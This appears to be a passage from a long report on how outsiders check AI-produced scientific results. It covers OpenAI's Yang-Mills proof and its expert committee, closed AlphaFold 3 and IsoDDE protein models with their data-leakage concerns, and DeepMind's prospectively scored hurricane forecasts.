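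OpenAI said in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the new results. For Yang-Mills, it approached David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Gross recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026).

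OpenAI published the other two results immediately but let Gross's committee decide when to release the physics result, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported. The committee held back the 1,147-page proof because it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times.

Mathematicians complained about the secrecy. AGMAI, the group that had advised OpenAI on its October manuscripts, called for the details to be released immediately. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they hoped to publish the Lean proof the following week and promised a day's notice before any release. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147 pages would be published later.

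On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied that OpenAI had proved existence, and published about a million lines of Lean code. It still withheld the proof in ordinary language, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand". Mint reported that they had given no reason for keeping it secret. On 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement, the committee released this proof and all the other OpenAI material it held.

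### What the committee found

Lean checked the logic, so the committee had to establish whether the theorem in the code was the one OpenAI had announced. Members compared the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one.

The committee reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the first formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to identify the constructed theory as Yang-Mills theory.

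A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody claims to have constructed the sine function, and offers a formal proof that their function equals 0 at 0 and repeats every 2π. The proof may be valid, but a function that equals 0 everywhere has the same two properties. A stronger test, which only sine passes, would also require that the function's slope at 0 is 1 and that its second derivative is always minus the function itself.

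The committee wrote stronger tests for Yang-Mills, and the submission passed them. OpenAI therefore had a better result than its first theorem showed, but readers who relied only on the Lean checker would have had no good reason to believe the announcement. In the Navier–Stokes release, the Lean code had at least proved the right theorem.

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, but they did not say in that statement whose work it was. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten said Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that with ten Balabans the problem would have been solved by the 1990s. Lean cannot detect missing credit because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

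### The argument over the delay

The committee defended a short delay by arguing that a submission should come with an account of what it does and does not establish. Such an account could explain faults like the weak theorem and the missing credit. OpenAI had brought the members a claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought they were responsible for checking it before distributing it. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not just OpenAI. They also pointed out that arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them.

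This would be a good argument if OpenAI had kept its claim private too. arXiv does not announce a paper's conclusions to the press while it holds the paper. OpenAI had already told the public that its model had proved the theorem, so the delay withheld only the evidence that critics needed to challenge that claim.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, made this objection repeatedly. He argued that a month of secrecy had left misleading claims unchallenged and served OpenAI's publicity. In *Getting Access*, he complained that the committee was keeping the proofs for its own use. He also argued that withholding the ordinary-language proof had little point once the Lean code was public, because other groups had begun using AI agents to write similar explanations from the code within hours.

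#### Does the proof meet the prize criteria?

Woit also disputed OpenAI's claim that the result is a key part of the Millennium problem. Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem excludes what it calls weak existence, or compactness, unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit. Woit says that OpenAI proved only this kind of existence.

A compactness argument shows that some limit exists without showing that the whole sequence approaches it. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... never settles down, but taking every second term gives a sequence whose limit is 0 or 1, depending on where you start. For Yang-Mills, a compactness argument might show that averages settle down along one series of ever finer grids, while another series could lead to a different theory. It would also establish little about the limiting theory's properties.

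Woit's objection is about whether the Lean proof establishes enough about the limiting theory, and doesn't imply that the proof is wrong. The committee's stronger tests presumably concern some of that theory's properties, but Woit says that OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. According to Mint, the committee judged that OpenAI had cleared the first part of the problem. That judgement is more credible because the committee includes Jaffe, one of the two people who wrote the criteria. But the Clay Mathematics Institute decides who gets the prize, and could not award it for this result because the problem also requires the mass gap. On 1 December, Antipov still described the puzzle as worth a million dollars.

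#### The claims beyond Yang-Mills

In addition to its result on pure Yang-Mills theory, which has no quarks, OpenAI claimed a rigorous construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and of a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and all the forces except gravity. The committee's verdict on 10 November covered only pure Yang-Mills theory.

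The material released on 25 November showed that the "completion" was a theory with a larger symmetry, SU(5). Woit objected that the theory cannot complete the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles mass in that model. He had guessed in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* that OpenAI might mean something like this, and noted that experiments had ruled out SU(5) unified theories long ago. When the committee released the files, its assessments of this theory and of quantum chromodynamics were still far from complete.

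The Standard Model claim seems to me the better example of harm from the delay. Outsiders waited 30 days to learn what OpenAI was claiming, and the claim was much less impressive than the announcement had suggested. For pure Yang-Mills theory, the public waited 15 days for evidence that largely supported the claim.

#### The committee changes its policy

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues acknowledged good arguments on both sides. They still thought a check before release was valuable, but accepted that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set it. They want physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society. Until then, the committee will immediately release whatever it receives.

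The committee marked every item as unassessed, listed the problems it already knew about, and said that release was not an endorsement. The main purpose of the delay was to let readers see the evidence and the warnings together. The committee also offered to look at other people's work on four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory. It has received several submissions, whose authors can still publish them at any time.

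OpenAI publicised its claim before the committee checked the proof, and the committee did not address this. A future committee could avoid the problem by agreeing to hold a proof only if its owner delays the announcement until the check is finished.

### Expert checking without secrecy

OpenAI's other results show that a company can ask experts for help without hiding the proof from everyone else. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI published the AI's output immediately and asked a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to check and explain it. Impagliazzo and Paturi had helped propose the hypothesis. 张 reports that the three warned people not to treat their involvement as certification, and said others must be able to reconstruct and question the result.

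In another example, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

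The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematical library, also confirmed that the code proved the usual statement of the hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that several separately written checkers accepted the full proof and that Andrew Sutherland published a log of the tests. Some additional checks were still running on 22 November, but outsiders had checked the main claim within about a day, without anyone needing to keep the code secret.

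The comparison is a little unfair to the Yang-Mills committee. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state (every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2), and mathematicians agree on the meaning of each term. For Yang-Mills, the experts first had to decide what a formal theorem should state, which takes time and judgement. But the code could have been public while they did this, and other specialists might then have noticed the weak theorem sooner.

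### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians faced the limits of delegated checking long before AI models wrote proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that he had developed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal-sized balls can fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, which is the density of a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof combined roughly 300 pages of text with a vast number of computer calculations.

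The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published a version of the proof in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the whole proof. His team finished in 2014, using two programs similar to Lean. This confirmed the conjecture, but the formal proof followed a revised version of the argument, so it did not check every line the referees had read.

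The Yang-Mills committee had an easier job in one respect. It received a formal proof at the start, so its members could concentrate on the statement instead of checking thousands of calculations. In Hales's case, everyone could understand the statement, but the twelve expert referees could not finish checking the proof. Hales made his papers and code public while the referees worked, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes without waiting for the panel's verdict.

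### What delegated checking needs

It is hard to judge how independent the committee was from OpenAI, the model's owner. OpenAI chose the chair, and the chair chose the other members. Gross is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, according to the institute's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. The institute had hosted an invitation-only workshop on AI and physics that ended three days before OpenAI's announcement. Woit reports that all six organisers were working for OpenAI, as an employee or as visiting scientists. None of the six was on the committee, and the committee's members were willing to criticise OpenAI's theorem and citations in public. Still, outsiders would have had less reason to worry if a professional society had chosen the members.

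The members could also benefit from seeing the proof first. Engadget reports that OpenAI said it would not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the expert groups would get credit for the explanations they wrote. Such credit is a sensible reward for difficult work, but a group that alone holds the proof gets a head start on those explanations. Releasing the proof to everyone at once removes this advantage.

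A committee needs the right expertise as well as good intentions. Woit complained that Jaffe was the only member who specialised in rigorous constructions of quantum field theories. But the committee spotted the weakness in OpenAI's theorem, which suggests it had enough expertise for that part of the job. It has since said it will recruit more experts. In a small field, though, the best-qualified people may be competitors. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, for instance, had been working on Yang-Mills together and publishing their material as they went.

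Outsiders don't have to trust the committee as much if it publishes its tests. When the committee released the Lean code on 10 November, it also published its validation and assessment, so other specialists could look for gaps in the tests and run the code themselves. Before then, they had to trust its members. A committee that can't publish a proof could still publish the exact theorem and the tests it used, which would at least let outsiders see whether it had asked the right questions.

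The committee also needs a deadline, set before it sees the material, for publishing the proof even if it has not finished checking it. Otherwise a committee that wants to be convinced first could hold a difficult proof for years, as the Kepler referees might have done if Hales had given his work only to them. The right length of time probably depends on the subject, but the Yang-Mills committee showed that it could release unfinished work with clear warnings. A deadline would not suit a result that was dangerous to publish. Outsiders might never see the evidence for such a result, so the committee's independence and expertise would matter even more.

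## From AlphaFold to IsoDDE: a protein predictor closes in steps

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape may take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind and its drug-design spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, have given outsiders less access with each generation.

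| Model | What outsiders could use | Blind test |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Code and weights, from 2021 | CASP in 2020, before the code was public |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | A limited web server; from November 2024, the code, with weights for academics on request | CASP in 2024, through the web server |
| IsoDDE (February 2026) | A technical report only | No public result known |

### How CASP tests predictions

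In a *blind assessment*, the people making predictions cannot see the answers, either because somebody is withholding them or because the measurements are still under way. The best-known example in biology is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. According to CASP (2026), laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they are about to solve. The organisers publish the proteins' sequences, and research groups send in their predictions. Once the measured structures are available, independent assessors compare the predictions with them. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.

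Assessors score every entry on the same scale, so readers can compare groups directly. A standard score for single proteins, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. To compute it, assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find what percentage of its amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.) The score is the average of these four percentages. For example, if they are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the prediction scores 75.

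DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 on its own computers and submitted the predictions to the 2020 CASP contest. CASP describes many of that year's computed structures as rivalling experimental ones in accuracy. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold 2's accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems.

Biologists accepted this result months before DeepMind released the code in 2021, with good reason. AlphaFold 2 could not have memorised structures that nobody had published. The organisers chose the proteins, so DeepMind could not have picked a flattering set, and people outside the company scored the predictions. Dozens of other groups tried to predict the same structures, and their results showed how hard the task was.

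CASP can therefore show how often a closed model is right, at least for the kinds of protein in the contest. Entrants also estimate the accuracy of their own structures, so the contest tests something close to calibration. The organisers say these estimates have been consistently reliable. The contest gives less assurance about how an entrant made its predictions, because experts may adjust a model's output by hand. CASP17, the 2026 contest, lists 195 expert groups separately from 74 prediction servers, which answer automatically.

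DeepMind also has ties to the contest. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, sits on CASP17's scientific advisory board. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), STAT reported in 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about a year. These ties are less worrying because CASP publishes the predictions, so anyone can compare them with the measured structures and recompute the scores. Outsiders don't have to take the assessors' word, as they did for two weeks with the Yang-Mills committee.

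### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper describing it on 8 May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode (a description of the program's steps that a computer cannot run) and a web server for non-commercial use. The server allowed ten predictions a day, and users could choose small molecules only from a fixed list.

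Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, sent *Nature* an open letter dated that month, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that nobody outside the company could test one of the paper's central claims, that the model works on new drug-like molecules. They also expected turning the pseudocode into a working program to take months. By the end of May, more than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

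Under the daily limit, one user would have needed 260 days to run a benchmark of 2,600 structures. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* thought the complaint ridiculous, because the limit had risen to 20 and a dozen students could together run 7,000 structures a month. Even with that many students, which might get round the daily limit, no one could enter a molecule missing from the list.

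One of the letter's ten authors, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked repeatedly for the code during the review and never got it. GEN reports that he told the editors it would be a mistake to publish without code, and that *Nature* then published the revised paper without showing it to him.

#### Nature's defence

Johnson (2024) points out in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that *Nature*'s policy requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". The journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that *Nature* allows exceptions. She said the editors weigh many factors, including biosecurity, and that in such cases they work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode.

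Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science research, gave a commercial reason for withholding the method. He said that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. Biosecurity can also be a serious reason to withhold a method, but it does not seem to have been DeepMind's main one. Jumper reportedly said that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk.

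*Nature* argued more convincingly in an editorial on 22 May that private companies fund most of the world's research, much of which is never submitted to journals, so the editors would rather work with those companies than see them publish nothing. Critics replied that this was a double standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that *Nature* expects academics to provide their source code but had excused an industrial laboratory.

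Both sides had a point. The paper gave other scientists enough detail to begin rebuilding the model, which a press release would not have done. But readers assume that independent experts have been able to examine the work behind a *Nature* paper, and in this case a reviewer had asked for the code and not received it.

After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic announced that they would release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024, they published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied, a form of managed access. Academics could then test the model on molecules they chose, but companies still could not use it commercially.

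#### A blind test through the web server

Johnson wrote in July 2024 that no third party had verified the results in the AlphaFold 3 paper. That year's CASP was already under way, and outsiders could use the public server to make entries. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that the server did about as well as the best methods when assessors counted only each method's top-ranked prediction, and slightly worse when they counted the best of five. For complexes of several proteins, it did slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2, but this advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates.

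Even a tightly limited server allowed a useful check. CASP16 had a little over 150 targets, which one user could run in about two weeks at ten a day. But outsiders could not test the claim about new drugs in the same way, because the server accepted only a fixed list of molecules.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

Several teams built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 instead of waiting for DeepMind's. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-1, the start-up Chai Discovery built Chai-1, and ByteDance built Protenix. AlQuraishi's group worked on OpenFold3. Each team wrote its own code, guided by the published method, and trained its own weights.

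This work is closer to replication than to reproduction, because nobody reran DeepMind's program. But the teams relied heavily on the same public collection of measured structures, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), so an error there could mislead all of them. A rebuilt model that matches the original is good evidence that the published method works roughly as described. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret, because the original claim might be wrong or the paper might have left out an important detail.

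The rebuilt models came close to fully matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. But AlphaFold 3 still beat two of them, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, on the hardest cases in a benchmark of drug-like molecules, according to an Endpoints News report carried by Patsnap.

The rebuilds also differ greatly in accuracy. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) compares them on 164 recently published structures of antibodies attached to their targets. Protenix predicted 50.0% of the contact regions acceptably, Boltz-1 25.0%, OpenFold3 21.9% and Chai-1 16.7%. These figures come from a competing team, but they suggest that starting from the same paper doesn't guarantee similar accuracy.

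An open copy also lets scientists do experiments that the owner of a closed model might never think of. AlQuraishi's earlier project, OpenFold, was a rebuild of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain. In an experiment that nobody could have done by querying a finished model, his team trained OpenFold only on proteins made of coils, known as alpha helices. It could still predict the rough shape of beta sheets, in which strands of the chain lie side by side. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than the shapes in its training data.

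Users of an open model can also check individual predictions more thoroughly. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) compares 25 predictions for each pairing of a protein with a drug-like molecule, and tests whether predictions that agree more closely are more accurate. Anyone with an open model can generate 25 predictions and make the same comparison, but outsiders have only the predictions that a closed model's owner publishes.

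### IsoDDE's claims

Isomorphic announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026. It described the results in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), but kept the system private. This time it gave outsiders neither pseudocode nor a web server.

The most striking claim is about IsoDDE's performance on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 measured structures in which a protein is bound to a smaller molecule called a ligand, as many drugs are. The benchmark groups the structures by how closely they resemble earlier ones that a model may have trained on. A model that has only memorised its training data should do badly on the group least similar to those earlier structures. IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of that group and AlphaFold 3 on 23%, according to the Endpoints report. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026)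 explains that scientists who use this benchmark usually count a prediction as a success if the ligand's atoms are, on average, within about 2 ångströms of their measured positions.

The least familiar group is fairly small. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four other models on 83 of its structures. If Isomorphic used a similar number, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the 27-point gap between the models has a standard error of about seven. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could plausibly be from about 13 to 41 points.

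Isomorphic Labs (2026) also reported that, on 334 antibody test cases, IsoDDE produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. The company says IsoDDE can beat slow physics-based simulations at predicting binding affinity, which is how strongly a molecule sticks to a protein.

Isomorphic also says that IsoDDE did better than all other deep-learning methods on CASP16's "blind binding affinity prediction task". The task was blind for the groups that entered in 2024, but Isomorphic reported its score in 2026, apparently after running the model when the answers were already public.

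IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins, from its amino acid sequence alone. When Isomorphic then specified the ligands, the model placed two of them within 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms of their measured positions, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Those are very accurate predictions, but laboratory scientists had already discovered the pocket. Isomorphic chose this example and did not put the prediction on record beforehand, so readers can't tell how many similar attempts failed.

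Independent scientists were impressed anyway. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", and added that "we know nothing of the details". James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, who had helped write the 2024 letter, said the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups. Neither has an obvious motive to flatter a closed model, but they were judging figures that the company had measured itself. They probably found those figures easier to trust because AlphaFold 2 had done so well in a contest that DeepMind did not run.

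### What the technical report leaves out

Isomorphic does not explain which changes to the model produced the gains. Michael Schaarschmidt, its director of machine learning, credited a "combination of everything", including major changes to the architecture. It is also unclear which models make up the engine.

Isomorphic gives a cutoff date for IsoDDE's training data but does not disclose what the data contained. *STORM* (2026), which describes a rival model for binding affinity, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons for this reason. Isomorphic has issued a second version of its technical report, which *OriDynamics* (2026) cites, but in November *STORM* still described the composition of the data as undisclosed.

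Pat Walters, a veteran computational chemist, told Endpoints that Isomorphic had not described how it separated its training data from its test data. He was worried about *data leakage*, where test cases, or near copies of them, get into the training data. The model can then score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

#### How leakage inflates a score

Suppose a model correctly predicts 30% of unfamiliar structures and 90% of structures in its training data. Its developer tests it on 100 structures, believing them all to be unfamiliar, but 25 were in the training data. On average, the model gets 22.5 of those 25 right and 22.5 of the other 75, so it scores 45%, although its success rate on unfamiliar structures is only 30%.

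An outsider with the list of training data could find the 25 leaked structures, remove them and get the correct figure. Without the list, an outsider can't tell whether a score of 45% comes from a good model or a faulty test.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much leakage could matter for IsoDDE. Suppose it were no better than AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar structures, with a success rate of 23%, and got 95% of leaked ones right. To score 50%, it would need leaks in 37.5% of the test, which seems unlikely for a competent team that set a cutoff date. If only 10% of the test had leaked, IsoDDE's success rate on the rest would be 45%, still well ahead of AlphaFold 3 but by less than the company reported.

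#### Why a cutoff date is not enough

A cutoff date can refer to when a laboratory deposited a structure in the PDB or to when the PDB made it public, which is often months later. *BioEmu2* (2026), which describes another model of biological molecules, excludes 584 Runs N' Poses structures, more than a fifth of the benchmark, because laboratories had deposited them by 30 September 2021, a common cutoff date, but the PDB released them later. A developer who filtered by deposit date could train on all of them and still truthfully report that cutoff.

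Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to get drug companies' unpublished structures, so a test structure that resembles nothing in the public database might still closely resemble one used in training. Schaarschmidt says Isomorphic also uses synthetic training data. If this includes predictions from an earlier model trained on the test structures, the answers could leak indirectly into the new model's training.

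None of this shows that leakage happened. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now runs a company that competes with Isomorphic, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is making large gains with public data. But outsiders can't rule leakage out, whereas they can often detect it in an open model. *STORM* reports that AQAffinity, whose developers published its code, weights and training details, was trained on newer databases that overlap with *STORM*'s tests. Readers therefore know that its score on those tests would be misleading.

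### Why Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE closed

Isomorphic has a strong commercial reason for secrecy. It has raised $600 million and signed deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. If it published the method, rivals could use it to look for the same drugs. A full list of training data might also show which companies had shared structures with Isomorphic. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, says it has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce", though he hopes the results will "galvanize" other teams.

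Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on its own website and did not claim that it was peer-reviewed, so it also avoided what had annoyed critics most in 2024. Wankowicz and colleagues had objected to the AlphaFold 3 paper appearing in a journal because, they said, it disclosed about as much as an announcement on a company website should. Announcing IsoDDE on a website is more honest about the status of the evidence, but it gives other scientists less to work from. *Nature*'s editors could fairly cite IsoDDE as an example of what happens when companies bypass journals.

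Isomorphic's partners may get to see how well IsoDDE works, but their experience would not settle whether the published scores are right. Jaderberg says the company has built other versions that use different data, including some for work with partners.

Clinical trials would not settle whether IsoDDE's predictions are accurate, either. A trial tests whether a drug is safe and effective. The drug could fail because it is toxic, even if IsoDDE predicted exactly how it binds, and one success would be little evidence that thousands of other predictions are right. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind, said early in 2026 that he expected Isomorphic's first trials to begin by the end of the year.

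### OpenDDE tries to catch up

In July 2026, Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, an open model that it says reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy at predicting how molecules fit together. The team published the code, weights and details of the training data. Isomorphic had not explained its method, so Aureka tried to match IsoDDE's results with its own.

*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, the paper that introduced OpenDDE, is less definite later on, where it says that OpenDDE is "narrowing the gap to IsoDDE" on antibodies but that a gap remains. The team could not run IsoDDE, so it presumably relied on Isomorphic's published scores. If leakage inflated those scores, OpenDDE may be closer to IsoDDE than it appears.

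Comparisons also depend on how a developer picks the prediction it scores, because these models can generate many candidates for the same structure. On the recent antibody structures, OpenDDE succeeded 66.4% of the time when it chose its own best candidate, and 80.1% when the researchers used the measured structure to choose. A drug designer does not have the measured structure yet, so the lower figure is more useful. Anyone can rerun OpenDDE under either rule, but outsiders have to rely on what Isomorphic reports for IsoDDE.

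If other groups confirm OpenDDE's results, Isomorphic's claims will become more believable, because such accuracy will clearly be possible with public data. This still won't show that Isomorphic measured its own model correctly.

### Has anyone tested IsoDDE blind?

CASP17 would have been a good opportunity. It ran from May to August 2026 and included two of the tasks on which Isomorphic had reported large gains, predicting how antibodies attach to their targets and how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. The organisers had chosen both because deep learning had done poorly on them in earlier contests.

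The results came out at the end of November. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, generates candidates with several prediction engines and selects among them. Xinhua covered only this team's results, so its report does not show whether Isomorphic entered. No blind score for IsoDDE seems to be public.

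If Isomorphic did stay out, that would not be evidence that IsoDDE is bad, because a company with a strong reputation gains little from winning and could lose a lot by doing badly. But secrecy alone would not be much of a reason to stay out. CASP is open to everyone, and entrants submit predictions and a short description of their methods, not their code, weights or training data. DeepMind won acceptance for AlphaFold 2 this way while its code was still private.

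Isomorphic could publish dated predictions of protein structures that laboratories have not yet released, without waiting for the next contest.

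## Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts: testing calibration on events that have not happened yet

A *prospective prediction* is one put on record before anyone knows the outcome. From 12 June 2025, Google DeepMind published such predictions on a website called Weather Lab, as live AI forecasts of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). It kept the model's weights private until August 2026, so for the whole 2025 season outsiders could not run the model and had to judge it by how well its forecasts matched the storms.

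Testing a model's forecasts on future hurricanes rules out data leakage, the main doubt about IsoDDE's scores, because no model can train on the track of a hurricane that has not formed yet. The CASP protein contest also rules out leakage.

### What outsiders could see

The model, WeatherNext Cyclones, starts from the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. It repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Conventional models solve physical equations for how the air moves. WeatherNext Cyclones instead learned from records of past weather and of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

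Random noise inside the model makes each run different. In 2025, DeepMind produced 50 runs at a time, a set meteorologists call an ensemble. If hurricane-force winds reach Kingston in 35 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 70% chance of such winds there.

Outsiders could also read about the general method in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which described FGN, the type of network behind the cyclone model. It reported that FGN's three-day forecasts of storm position were about as accurate as two-day forecasts from GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. But outsiders could not run the cyclone model or confirm that staff were not adjusting its forecasts by hand.

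DeepMind also upgraded the tracker, the software that turns the network's output into a storm's path, strength and size, during the season, on 25 September. Alet, Andersson and colleagues disclosed the change in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) and said that it noticeably improved wind speed forecasts. The network stayed the same, but the record for 2025 mixes two versions of the system.

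*Nature*'s referees for this paper disagreed about whether DeepMind had shared enough code. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one thought the code was sufficient, while another objected that it lacked the model's architecture and weights. The second referee had already tested the live forecasts independently and found them better than existing models at predicting storm strength. Roland Dunbrack had no similar record of live predictions to consult when he reviewed AlphaFold 3.

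DeepMind released the code and weights on 6 August 2026, the day *Nature* published the paper. The release includes the version that ran in 2025, and kashif's *weathernext cyclones* lists that version as trained on data through 2024. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run it on archived weather data and compare its forecasts with the ones DeepMind posted. A match would be good evidence that the model produced the posted forecasts as claimed.

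### How the National Hurricane Center scored the forecasts

An audit by prospective prediction needs four things:

1. The forecaster fixes each prediction before the outcome is known.
2. Somebody else decides which events the forecaster must predict.
3. Somebody else measures what happened.
4. Everyone knows the scoring method in advance, and it covers every prediction.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, had a system like this long before AI models arrived. Every six hours, it forecasts the position and maximum wind speed of each active cyclone at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares its forecasts and those of the main computer models with the "best track", its considered estimate of where the storm went and how strong it was.

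The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. To be fair to every model, the NHC compares them only on occasions when all of them made a forecast. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors for the Atlantic in 2025:

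| Forecast | Track error at 24, 72 and 120 hours (nautical miles) | Intensity error at 24, 72 and 120 hours (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ensemble mean | 26.4, 66.5, 173.1 | 9.4, 14.6, 21.9 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1, 81.4, 168.5 | 9.3, 14.6, 20.4 |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 31.3, 87.4, 162.4 | 9.2, 17.7, 21.3 |
| European global model | 37.8, 102.7, 174.5 | 14.8, 29.6, 35.3 |
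| US global model | 46.0, 128.6, 362.3 | 12.8, 25.8, 32.2 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8, 293.5, 428.8 | 13.7, 31.0, 37.3 |

The baseline forecast is based on how storms usually behave and what the current storm is doing, without any information about the surrounding atmosphere. The NHC uses it to calculate skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error. At 72 hours, DeepMind's skill on track was (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5, or 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues say DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the NHC at up to 72 hours, which fairly describes the gap in skill, but by the same figures DeepMind's average error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's.

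DeepMind no longer had a lead in the Atlantic at 120 hours, though that comparison used only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, its track error at 96 hours was 27% smaller than the NHC's. It did less well there on intensity, with an average error of 16.7 knots at 120 hours, compared with 12.0 for HAFS-A, a physics-based model designed for hurricanes.

In the same test, another AI model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted tracks better than the centre's conventional model but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A model's good record on one kind of prediction is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

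Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model still had a smaller average track error than the official forecast and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The NHC dated its 2025 report 30 March, so its own figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

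### Weaknesses in the hurricane test

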